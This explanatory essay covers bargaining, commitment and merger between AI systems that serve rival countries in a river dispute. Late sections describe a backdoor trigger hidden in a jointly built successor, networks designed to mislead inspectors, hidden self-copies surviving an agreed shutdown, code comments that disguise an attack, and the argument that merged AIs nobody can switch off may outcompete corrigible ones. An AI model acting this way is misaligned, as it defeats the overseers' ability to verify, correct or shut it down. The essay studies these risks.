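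Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that this stops working if the group must also respect shared doubts, meaning that if nobody judges one plan to be at least as good as another, the group must not judge it so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, must decide whether to replace the status quo with a reform. The status quo gives each of them 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the chance of the state that favours Ann could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

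If the chance is 0.8, Ann expects $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 70 = 10$ from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he would expect 10 if the chance were 0.2. Under the rule, the group therefore can't judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. But the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weighted them equally would be certain the status quo was better.

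Kurata and Nakamura proved that under their rule a group can give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people share a single, exact set of probabilities. If they share a range instead, one person's tastes must decide everything. So even a complete exchange of models might not be enough for A and B if the shared model left some odds uncertain. But the result depends on a demanding rule, which Kurata and Nakamura criticized for respecting spurious unanimity. In their example, Ann and Bob doubt the status quo for opposite reasons, because she is thinking of the state that favours her and he is thinking of the other one.

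One solution is to respect unanimity only when the parties agree about which outcomes are better. The group can then use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura also discuss a test that leads to the same kind of rule and covers some cases in which tastes differ. A plan passes if everyone would still prefer it after swapping beliefs with each other. The bet on the cake fails because, with Bob's beliefs, Alice would expect only $0.1 \times 30 = 3$ from it, compared with 20 from half the cake. The war also fails. If B accepted A's estimate that A had a 0.8 chance of winning, B would expect only $0.2 \times 80 = 16$ units from fighting, compared with 42 from the split.

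A merged system built this way would not start the war, but A and B might never agree to build it. Dai's merged AI had averaged beliefs, and the original AIs turned it down because each was sure its own guess was right. The choice is theirs, and each expects to get 2.7 by refusing to merge and only 2 by agreeing. An outsider might still think the merged AI was wise to leave the safe alone, since the two guesses can't both be correct.

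## Who gets how much in the bargain?

Even if A and B agree on every fact about the river, they still have to choose a split. A war would leave A with an average of 48 units of water and B with an average of 32, so both prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal from such a range.

### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. Each side's gain is what it gets from a deal minus what it would expect without one. Nash's rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If A gets $x$ units, the product is

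$$(x-48)\,(100-x-32) = (x-48)(68-x).$$

This is largest when $x = 58$. A gets 58 units and B gets 42, so each gains 10, half of the 20 units that a war would waste.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, lists four conditions that together single out Nash's rule, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries between deals:

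- **Pareto optimality.** The rule never picks a deal if another would be better for one side and no worse for the other.
- **Symmetry.** Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- **Invariance to scale.** Changing the units or the zero point of one side's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing deals that the rule would not have picked doesn't change its choice.

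The first three conditions are enough to settle the river case. Invariance to scale lets A and B measure their gains from the disagreement point, so each starts at zero with 20 spare units to share. Their positions are now identical, so they must get equal amounts, and Pareto optimality requires them to share all 20, which gives them 10 each. The fourth condition matters when one side has options that the other lacks.

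Invariance to scale also means that nobody has to decide how A's utilities compare with B's. If B counted its water in tenths of a unit, every product would be ten times as large, but 58 would still give the largest product. A and B could therefore use Nash's rule to choose a split and then look for a common utility function that produces it.

Haggling can lead to the same result. Suppose A and B take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse into war. If both play as well as possible, the one who makes the first offer gets about 10.5 of the 20 spare units. If the chance of collapse is only 1 per cent, that share falls to 10.05 units, and the split gets closer to Nash's as the chance shrinks.

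### When fair rules disagree

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs in Scott Alexander's essay used a different rule and merged their values in proportion to each side's chance of winning a war. On the river, this rule would give A 60 units and B 40. Both get more than they could expect from fighting, but A now takes 12 of the 20 spare units and B takes 8. The stronger side always prefers this rule to Nash's. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, Nash's rule would give it 82 units and the proportional rule would give it 90.

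The essay, as quoted on LessWrong, compares this merger with a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. A merged AI could use each resource for the product it suits best, without needing to trade, and would present a united front to a third party. These advantages would apply equally to a mix of 58 and 42, so they are reasons to merge but not reasons to choose any particular ratio.

A third rule, from the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped to gain. In the original river problem, that was 20 units for both A and B, so the rule gives the same split as Nash's. The two rules can give different splits when one side could hope to gain more than the other. Suppose a war would leave both countries with nothing, and B has so little farmland that it can use at most 50 units. Nash's rule gives each country 50. A could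 have hoped for 100 and B for only 50, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A twice as much as B, 66.7 units against 33.3.

Each system has a reasonable argument for the rule that favours its country. B can point out that the two would have split the river equally if B had more farmland. Its lack of land rules out only the splits that would have given B more than half, which nobody was going to choose. A can reply that an equal split gives B everything it could use, but gives A only half of what it could use. If A insists on 66.7 units and B on 50, their claims add up to 116.7, and they will fight unless at least one of them gives way.

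Neither rule is obviously correct. Nash's rule can make a side worse off when there is more to share. Suppose failure to agree would again leave both countries with nothing, and a joint reservoir would benefit each by 75 units. The only alternatives are to give one country 100 units and the other nothing. Nash's rule picks the reservoir. Engineers then replace the design with one that would benefit A by 100 units and B by 70. Nash's rule picks the new design, so B loses 5 units, even though a lottery between the new design and giving B everything could have left both countries with more than 75 on average. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this problem by picking such a lottery, worth an average of 76.9 units to each country, but it violates the fourth condition.

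*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when AI agents follow different rules of fairness. In one game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives equal gains, and a coin toss between them gives the largest product of average gains, $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$, compared with 4 for either concert.

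Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with only one sensible way to cooperate. In bargaining games like the one about concerts, they did slightly worse if they followed the same fairness rule and much worse if they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents mistook their partner's attempt at a fairer division for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of rules they would accept, and had them switch rules at random when their partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules ends up following its partner's rule if the partner accepts only one. In the river example, if A accepts either Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and B accepts only Nash's, B gets its 50 units. Each side therefore has a reason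 to be less flexible than the other, although both lose if neither is flexible at all.

These agents were small programs in simple games, and each had exact information about its partner's goal. They could not discuss which rule was fairer. Superintelligent systems could, but they might hide their goals.

### Threats and races to commit

A side can improve its terms under Nash's rule by making war more destructive. Suppose B plants explosives in the canals, so that a war would destroy 40 units of water a year instead of 20. The winner would get 60 units, so A now expects $0.6 \times 60 = 36$ from fighting and B expects $0.4 \times 60 = 24$. That leaves 40 spare units, and Nash's rule gives each country 20 of them. A gets 56 units and B gets 44, which is 2 more than B would get without the explosives.

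More generally, if a war would destroy $c$ units, Nash's rule gives B

$$0.4\,(100-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 40 + 0.1c.$$

B gets its largest share of a deal if a war would destroy the whole river, because the split is then equal. A gets its largest share if a war would destroy nothing, because its better odds of winning are then worth the most. B risks getting 24 units instead of 32 if it plants the explosives and the talks fail, so they are worth planting only if B thinks the chance of failure is below 20 per cent. B may therefore plant them if the systems expect to reach a deal, even though it would not if it expected a war.

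The proportional rule removes this incentive, since A gets 60 units and B gets 40 however destructive a war would be. But it gives both sides more reason to build weapons that would help them win. If a war would destroy 20 units, each percentage point added to A's chance of winning gives A 0.8 more units under Nash's rule and 1 more under the proportional rule.

A could refuse to give B anything extra in response to a threat, but it would have to tell extortion from ordinary bargaining, and the two can look the same from outside. Suppose B diverts ten units of A's water and offers to stop if A pays. This is an offer to trade if B needs the water for its crops, and extortion if B diverts it only to get the payment. To tell which it is, A would need to know whether B would still divert the water if A could never pay, and A can't observe that. B could even plant a few unneeded fields to make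 it look as if it needs the water.

It can be just as hard to tell a threat from a principled refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses an experiment in which one person proposes how to split some money and another either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. People usually reject splits they consider unfair, even though accepting would make them richer. Someone who carries out a threat also takes a loss, in order to punish the other side for refusing a demand. If A rejects 49 units, it might think it is defending fairness, while B thinks A is trying to extort more.

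A threat works only if the other side believes it. Once A has refused to pay, B gains nothing by blowing up the canals, so A might expect B to back down. B can solve this by committing irreversibly, such as by handing the explosives to a machine that will set them off automatically if A doesn't pay. The agenda compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash, but if both drivers do it, they crash.

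On the river, A could commit to fighting unless it gets 67 units, because B would rather have the remaining 33 than the 32 it expects from a war. B could likewise commit to fighting unless it gets 51. The table shows how much A and B would get, in that order, if they used Nash's rule whenever neither had committed.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 58, 42 | 49, 51 |
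| A commits | 67, 33 | 48, 32 |

Each side wants to commit first, but to stay flexible if the other has already committed. If they must choose at the same moment, in one equilibrium each commits with a probability of 0.9. They then go to war 81 per cent of the time, and on average A gets 49.9 units and B gets 33.9, barely more than if they had never negotiated.

It isn't clear whether making the systems more transparent would help. According to the agenda, a country under close observation would find it harder to build a doomsday device in secret. But transparency also makes commitments more effective, since throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken only works if the other driver can see it.

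The agenda suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side threatens to fight only if the other refuses a particular split. Any split that gives A between 49.9 and 66.1 units would be better for both than the gamble in the table. But A and B would have to name the same split, so they would need to use the same bargaining solution. Even slightly different estimates of each other's prospects could make the plan fail. A longer procedure with several rounds of offers might make such failures less likely.

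### Lying about preferences

So far each system has known what the other wants. If the systems don't know this, Nash's rule gives them a reason to lie about it. Suppose a war would leave both countries with nothing, and A values every unit of water equally. If B does too, they split the river equally. But if B's utility is the square root of its water, Nash's rule maximises $x\sqrt{100-x}$, where $x$ is A's share, which gives A 66.7 units and B only 33.3. The square root means that B dislikes gambling with its water, so it fears a breakdown in the talks more than A does. B could gain 16.7 units by convincing A that it also values every unit equally.

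A better-designed rule can't fully solve this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of something, and either might value it more, no rule can guarantee all of the following:

- They trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither can gain by lying about their valuation.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
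- Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

Suppose A wants to buy a canal from B, and each system's valuation is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 40 units of water. If A has to pay more when it reports a higher valuation, it will understate its valuation, and B will similarly overstate its own. One way to keep both honest is to give each the whole gain from the trade, so that neither could get more by lying. But this pays out the gain twice, so somebody else has to cover the difference.

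Without a subsidy, the best possible rule lets A buy the canal only if its valuation is at least 10 units higher than B's. If the canal is worth 25 units to A and 18 to B, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. On average, the best rule loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains. Greater intelligence would not remove this loss, because the proof assumes that both sides reason perfectly. A and B could remove it if they had a way to inspect each other's valuations instead of asking.

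The same problem can make war unavoidable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2011) about two sides that don't know each other's military strength. A rule that always keeps the peace has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it could be. The rule can't save water by giving a weak A less, because a weak A would then claim to be strong.

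When A and B had each tested their weapons in secret, A expected 60 units from a war if its weapons were strong, and B expected 44 if its own were. A rule that always kept the peace would need at least 104 units, which is more than the river holds. If a war destroyed 24 units instead of 20, these expectations would fall to 57 and 41.8, and the river would hold enough for both. So B's explosives might make peace easier, even though B planted them to get a larger share.

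### Improving the outcome without choosing a split

Some methods are meant to make failed negotiations less harmful, whatever split the sides would have reached. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a contest that leaves every side at least as well off as in the original, however the sides would have played it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

A surrogate goal is one example. In the agenda's version, a threatener demands 5 units from a target. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose A threatens B's largest dam. B's system could adopt the goal of protecting a worthless monument, and treat losing it as just as bad as losing the dam. If A would lose only 1.9 by destroying the monument, A does slightly better by threatening that instead, because B's system will give in as often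 as before. If B's system refuses and A carries out the threat, B loses only the monument.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists two advantages of surrogate goals over a commitment never to give in to threats. They don't harm the other side, and the people who adopt them don't have to know how strong their bargaining position is. The main disadvantage is that the other side might ignore the new goal, in which case changing the system's behaviour could do more harm than good. A also has to believe that B's system will give up water to save a worthless monument. Once the system cares about the monument, it may want another surrogate goal to protect that one. Since each new goal has to be a more tempting target than the last, B could end up giving away more than it would have with only one.

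*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a more general method called a token game. The players write their moves on paper, having agreed in advance what they will really do for each combination of written moves. In one example, two players face a version of Chicken in which each can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, but never would, because swerving is always better for that player. The table shows the payoffs for the first and second player.

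| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes. This gives the first player 8 and the second 0, and the first then pays the second 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as in the original. If they play both games the same way, neither can be worse off in the token game, and they don't have to agree on who would have won the original.

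This is why A and B can't just replace the war with a peaceful lottery. Making conflict less harmful can make the sides more aggressive. If both commit, a lottery for the whole river would give A an average of 60 units and B 40. With no war to fear, each would do better by committing, whatever the other did. Both would commit, and B would average 40 units instead of the 42 it would have received if both had stayed flexible.

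Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using an outside buyer to get around this. Suppose A and B agree that if both commit, they won't fight, but A will take only 48 units and B only 32. The remaining 20 units go to the third country, which pays for this right in advance. If it thinks there is an 81 per cent chance that both will commit, it should be willing to pay up to $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$ units' worth of other goods. A and B share the payment equally, so each gets an extra 8.1 whatever happens, and neither has any new reason to commit. If the third country is right about the odds, A now gets 58 on average and B gets 42, without a war.

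This works only if selling the right doesn't change how A and B behave. They must not promise to be stubborn to push up the price, and they must not learn anything about each other from what the buyer is willing to pay. The buyer must also be unable to influence them. The third country might therefore be a poor buyer, because it would get 20 units of water by provoking a quarrel between its neighbours.

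Negotiators could also build a similar safeguard into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute what they would normally do. If the result would be wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is at least as good for everyone. This guarantee assumes that both programs are otherwise fixed, so it doesn't protect A if B responds to the safeguard by writing a more demanding program.

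All these methods depend on assumptions about how the sides would behave. For token games, the main one is that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes this without proving it. A system might play differently once it knows that the worst outcome is no longer a war. The sides must also be able to make binding agreements.

Even then, A and B would have to agree on which improvement to adopt. A might want more than half of the third country's payment, for example. If they failed to agree, they would be left with the original contest. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several types of improvement on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between players made improvements to token games much more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing between the improvements harder, since payments can move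 gains from one player to the other.

### Would greater intelligence be enough?

Hibbard expected superintelligent systems to negotiate a common utility function after their owners had failed to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that people should not rely on this, even if every system faithfully serves its clients. Its main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both considered it a catastrophe. The article argues that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have failed to agree, because intelligence doesn't determine which of several reasonable deals to choose.

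If the two systems first try to agree on a bargaining solution, they face another bargain over the same water, because A does better under the proportional rule and B does better under Nash's. A rule for choosing rules would also favour one of them. The article calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Different priors could cause similar trouble. If one system thinks its threat is credible and the other takes it for a bluff, the conflict could escalate.

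Separate development makes a mismatch more likely, because each system learns to bargain with the partners it meets in training. The article compares this to differences between human cultures. When researchers asked people to propose how to split a sum of money, the average offer among Western university students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, but the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. The article treats this finding as weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers.

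In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call a training method solipsistic if it treats the rest of the world as fixed. A system trained this way may perform superbly on every test, but after its release, people and other AIs will change their behaviour in response to it. Often, everyone could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some much worse than others. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society steers towards the better ones, and argue that a system can't learn this just by getting better at fixed tasks.

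Trivedi and colleagues argue that predictions change what they predict, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone would react. Traders act on a reliable forecast of share prices until it stops being reliable, and people who hear that an epidemic is coming may stay at home. Two systems that try to predict each other also face a regress, because A has to model B's model of A, and so on. Each has to stop at some point, and they may stop at different depths.

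Being better at prediction can get an AI a worse deal. Suppose A can predict B perfectly, and B knows this. B can then commit to demanding 51 units, confident that A will foresee the commitment and accept the remaining 49, because fighting would get A only 48 on average.

These arguments show that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but they don't show that failure is likely. Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion covers only systems trained as if the world were fixed, and they recommend testing systems against partners that adapt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's article says that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to work out a fair rule together, but that training isn't guaranteed to produce such systems. The stakes in the river dispute also favour agreement, because Nash's rule and the proportional rule differ by 2 units, while a war would waste 20. A system that cared about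 its country would have a strong reason to give up the 2 units unless it had made an irreversible commitment or was convinced that the other side would give way first.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's article concludes that developers may be better placed to solve the problem than the systems they build, because developers know less about which bargaining solution would favour them and so have less reason to fight over it. If the builders of A and B chose a rule before anyone knew which country would be stronger, neither could tell whether Nash's rule or the proportional rule would give its country more water. They could give both systems the chosen rule, or build one system together. The article favours a joint system because it would leave the AIs nothing to bargain over, but says many developers would probably find it easier to arrange separate systems that use the same rule. In a close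 race, developers might learn a rival's rule too late to change their own.

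## What would make the agreement hold?

Even if the developers of A and B choose a rule early enough, one system may later become strong enough to ignore it. Suppose the rule gives A 58 units of water a year and B 42, and both systems know that A will finish a new weapon in a year. A now has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, so B can expect 32 units a year if it fights now. The weapon will raise A's chance to 0.9. A will then expect 72 units a year from a war and won't accept less, whatever it promised earlier, so B will get at most 28.

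A could try to compensate B in advance. The most it can offer in the first year is the whole river, so over $n$ years B would receive at most

$$100 + 28(n-1) = 72 + 28n$$

units. Fighting at once gives B an average of $32n$, which is more if $n$ is greater than 18. B may also get less than 28. Once A has the weapon, B can expect only 8 units from a war, and Nash's rule would then give it 18. The table shows B's total water over different periods. In the two middle columns, B gets the whole river in the first year.

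| Years | B fights at once | B waits, then gets 28 a year | B waits, then gets 18 a year | A keeps its promise of 42 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 212 | 172 | 210 |
| 10 | 320 | 352 | 262 | 420 |
| 18 | 576 | 576 | 406 | 756 |
| 30 | 960 | 912 | 622 | 1,260 |

A also loses from this. It can expect 48 units a year from an immediate war and 58 from the deal, so it would be better off if it could make itself unable to break its promise. Neither system has a secret, and they agree about the odds now and later, so pooling their models would not prevent the war. A lottery wouldn't help either, because A could lose the draw and attack anyway.

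The change in A's strength causes the war. If A could convince B that its own chance of winning would never rise above 0.85, it could settle for 68 units and leave B the 32 that B expects from fighting at once. Governments have tried to reassure each other by allowing inspections. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to monitor military activities. But a superintelligent system's next advantage might be an idea, such as a new way to break into a rival's computers, and surveillance flights could not reveal that.

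According to the agenda, an agent can also earn trust by repeatedly keeping its word. This gives A a reason to be honest as long as it needs B's cooperation, but A might not need B again after winning a war for the whole river.

People often solve commitment problems with courts, but no court could force a superintelligent system to do anything. Wei Dai thinks enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. His example is academic research. Universities can easily enforce an agreement to reward people for publishing papers, but not one to reward them for working on the most important problems, so researchers concentrate on publishing. If he is right, AIs that could enforce their own deals would cooperate much more than people do, even if they were no better at bargaining.

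### Building a successor together

Dai's 2008 message about merging was mainly an argument about enforcement. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows more than the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by building a joint successor.

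The original AIs would need to check the successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. B can watch every component go into the successor, but if A shows B some code and claims to be running it, B has to take A's word for it.

On the river, A and B could agree on a design, build the successor at a site they both monitor, transfer their dams to it and then shut themselves down. If A transferred all its dams first, B could keep its own and attack. They could reduce this risk by taking turns handing over one dam at a time. If each started with 50 dams, neither could get more than one dam ahead by stopping. The successor would also become able to defend the deal as it gained dams. After each side had handed over 30, the successor would control 60, and A and B would have 20 each.

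Once the transfer is complete, A's weapon belongs to a system that has no reason to use it against B's country. The commitment problem disappears because no separate A is left to break the promise. But A and B must finish the transfer before the balance of power changes. If the weapon is ready when A has handed over only five dams, A may do better by keeping the other 45 and going to war.

Dai's alternative was for the AIs to rewrite themselves so that each pursues the common utility function. This would work just as well, he wrote, if they could enforce and verify the agreement, perhaps with help from a trusted third party. Without a third party, neither AI would want to rewrite itself first. If A did, it would count damage to B's farms as a loss and might be slower to defend its own country's water. B could then keep its old goal and take advantage.

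Dai noticed that a society of AIs might stop merging this way when only two were left, since there would be no third party. The difficulty could arise earlier. If a third system, C, supervised a merger between A and B, it would be helping to create a rival stronger than itself. C might refuse, demand something in return or secretly sabotage the work, so A and B would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

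### Programs that read each other's code

A and B might not need a third party if each could make its own behaviour depend on the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 using program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models using such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs below. On the river, cooperating could mean leaving the other side's dams alone, and defecting could mean seizing them.

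| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, both get 3. If A switches to any other program, the programs no longer match, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

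Programs that can read each other's code are able to cooperate, but this does not guarantee that they will. A program can ignore what it reads and always take the same action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that, as a result, any equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomize is also an equilibrium of the program game. For example, if both sides submit programs that always defect, neither can do better by changing only its own program.

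Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. One extra space in B's code would make A defect, and systems from different developers would have little code in common. A program called FairBot responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. This looks as if it would go on forever, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem provides a way out. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument for cooperation has four steps:

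1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from the FairBots' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. He showed that two FairBots with such limits still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. They need only a fairly short proof of how the encounter will end, so neither has to simulate the other. Simulation would never finish, because each simulation would contain another one.

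A program that looks more trusting can do worse. Suppose each side cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The same four steps then apply to the statement "both programs defect", so both find a proof of it and defect. So two systems could go to war even though each tried to give the other the benefit of the doubt.

Formal proofs are impractical for most complicated programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters, so one side's strategy responds to the model's prediction of what the other side's code will do. This should work on a much wider range of programs, but it lacks the guarantee a proof would provide. A could write code that B's interpreter is likely to misread, for example by adding comments that describe an attack as routine maintenance.

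A language model that plays a program game commits itself only through the program it submits. The other side can read that program, but not the intentions of the model that wrote it, and the model could write a different program for the next game. Such a commitment may be enough for a narrow deal. A and B could let a short program control the gates of the dams, and both could check that it releases 42 units a year to B. They wouldn't need to understand each other's goals, but they would need to know that A couldn't replace the program or destroy the dams once it had its weapon.

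They would also have to be sure that the program controlled the gates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's source code, but nothing guarantees that the code determines which button the robot presses. The agenda suggests that physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else, might help.

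### Can a system prove what it wants?

A merger covers far more than a few gates, so A and B would need to know their successor's goals. When Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, one reader raised the problem that a neural network's utility function may be very hard to write down.

Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't have to write their utility functions down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that rate outcomes, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two ratings. He accepted that they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. He expected any AIs that couldn't separate their goals from the rest of their networks to lose out to nearly as intelligent AIs that could, because those could merge.

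In a later discussion, Dai added that AIs with simpler values would find it easier to merge and to represent their values explicitly, which he thought was bad for safety. An AI that wants only paperclips can describe its goal in a few lines. A system that faithfully serves a country has to care about farms, health, customs and much else, and may have to leave some of this out to make a deal its rival can check.

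Hibbard's design keeps the model of the world separate from the calculation of utility, so A and B could read how much weight the successor gave to each person. They would still have to check that its learned models of those people were accurate.

In a trained network without this separation, A and B would first have to find the parts that represent its goal. They would then have to work out how those parts would rate situations the network has never encountered, confirm that the ratings determine what it does, and show that the goal would survive further learning.

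Human researchers are a long way from being able to prove what a neural network will try to achieve. Goodfire (2026), a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reported in May that researchers had found a lot of structure in the representations networks use, but had made little progress in understanding how the networks' parameters perform computations on them. It isn't obvious how to divide a network into parts. Goodfire notes that the obvious candidates, such as single neurons and whole layers, don't always correspond to a single computation that people can interpret. The company has developed a method that it says brings researchers closer to understanding the parameters, but understanding how a network computes is not the same as proving what it will try to achieve.

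A can't fill this gap by testing the successor. Suppose B secretly trains the successor to favour B's country whenever a sensor reports one particular number out of $2^{64}$ possibilities. If A runs a billion tests with different random numbers, its chance of hitting that number is about one in 18 billion, while B could trigger the hidden behaviour whenever it liked.

A could insist on supervising the training. A and B could both approve the data and the training program, and each could repeat the training to confirm that it produced the same network. This would make sabotage harder, but they still wouldn't know what goals the network had learned. Human developers already have this problem with systems they train themselves. A and B could follow every step of an honest procedure and still give their dams to a successor whose goals neither shared.

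Superintelligent systems would presumably be much better than people at analysing neural networks, but they might also be better at designing networks that mislead whoever analyses them. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, one participant saw no reason to expect such systems to cheat each other more successfully than people do, since they would also be better at detecting cheating. Another doubted that the ability to detect deception would improve faster than the ability to deceive. Neither had evidence about superintelligent systems. A and B could make deception easier to detect by choosing a simple design for their successor, though that system might be less capable.

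### Copies and other ways to cheat

Even a perfectly honest successor would not be safe if A hadn't really shut itself down. A reader of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* pointed out that people find it hard to hide from a government because they have bodies, while software can copy itself anywhere in the world, so it could break an agreement and be very difficult to punish.

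Dai answered with a general argument he had made to the economist Robin Hanson, who found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. Evolution has tried only a small range of possible minds, and AI designers will be able to explore many more. Some of those minds should coordinate much better than people do, and competition should favour them. Another reader replied that cooperation isn't always an advantage in evolution, because an organism does best if it can enjoy the benefits without contributing. Dai said he meant cooperation with a way of ensuring that both sides do their part.

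This argument makes it more likely that some AIs will find a way to guarantee each other's cooperation, but it doesn't explain how they could rule out hidden copies. B can check the successor by inspecting one system in one place, but to confirm that A is gone, it has to show that no copy exists on any computer. A surviving copy would have lost the dams but would still know how they work, and it might be able to break into the successor's computers. B could reduce the danger by giving the successor enough power to defend itself and by monitoring the large data centres that a superintelligent system would probably need.

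Hanson also argued that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. This happened on a small scale in the experiment where copies of GPT-3.5 got in each other's way while trying to clear the road for an ambulance. Dai thought that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. If Hanson is right, A and B would have another reason to prefer building a single successor over rewriting themselves, because two separate systems with the same utility function could still misunderstand each other's plans.

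### Who can switch off the merged system?

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it allows people to shut it down or change how it works. Corrigibility lets people stop or correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but it also makes the system's promises less reliable. Suppose B has examined A completely and knows that A intends to keep the 58 to 42 split. If A's government can rewrite A next year, B also has to trust that government to keep the agreement.

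In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that a corrigible AI whose owners could also shut down or change its successors would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that wasn't corrigible, or wasn't corrigible in the same way. On the river, if only A's government could change the successor, it could wait until B had handed over its dams and then order the successor to give A's country 72 units. B would foresee this and refuse to merge. This is the same commitment problem as before, except that A's government is the one unable to bind itself.

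Giving each government its own off switch would not solve this. Either government could threaten to shut the successor down unless its country got more water, a threat that neither could make before the merger.

If nobody could switch the successor off, neither government could use it against the other, but people could not correct mistakes in its goals. Competition could push the governments towards accepting such a successor. Dai argued that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. A country that insisted on keeping control of its system might therefore have to compete alone against a group of merged systems. This made him pessimistic about some safety approaches that rely on human correction.

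One participant in the discussion thought the pressure to merge would build as AIs gradually became better at cooperating, much as human societies have over the past few centuries. Governments might then have time to negotiate shared control of a merged system before their own systems were under much pressure to merge without them.

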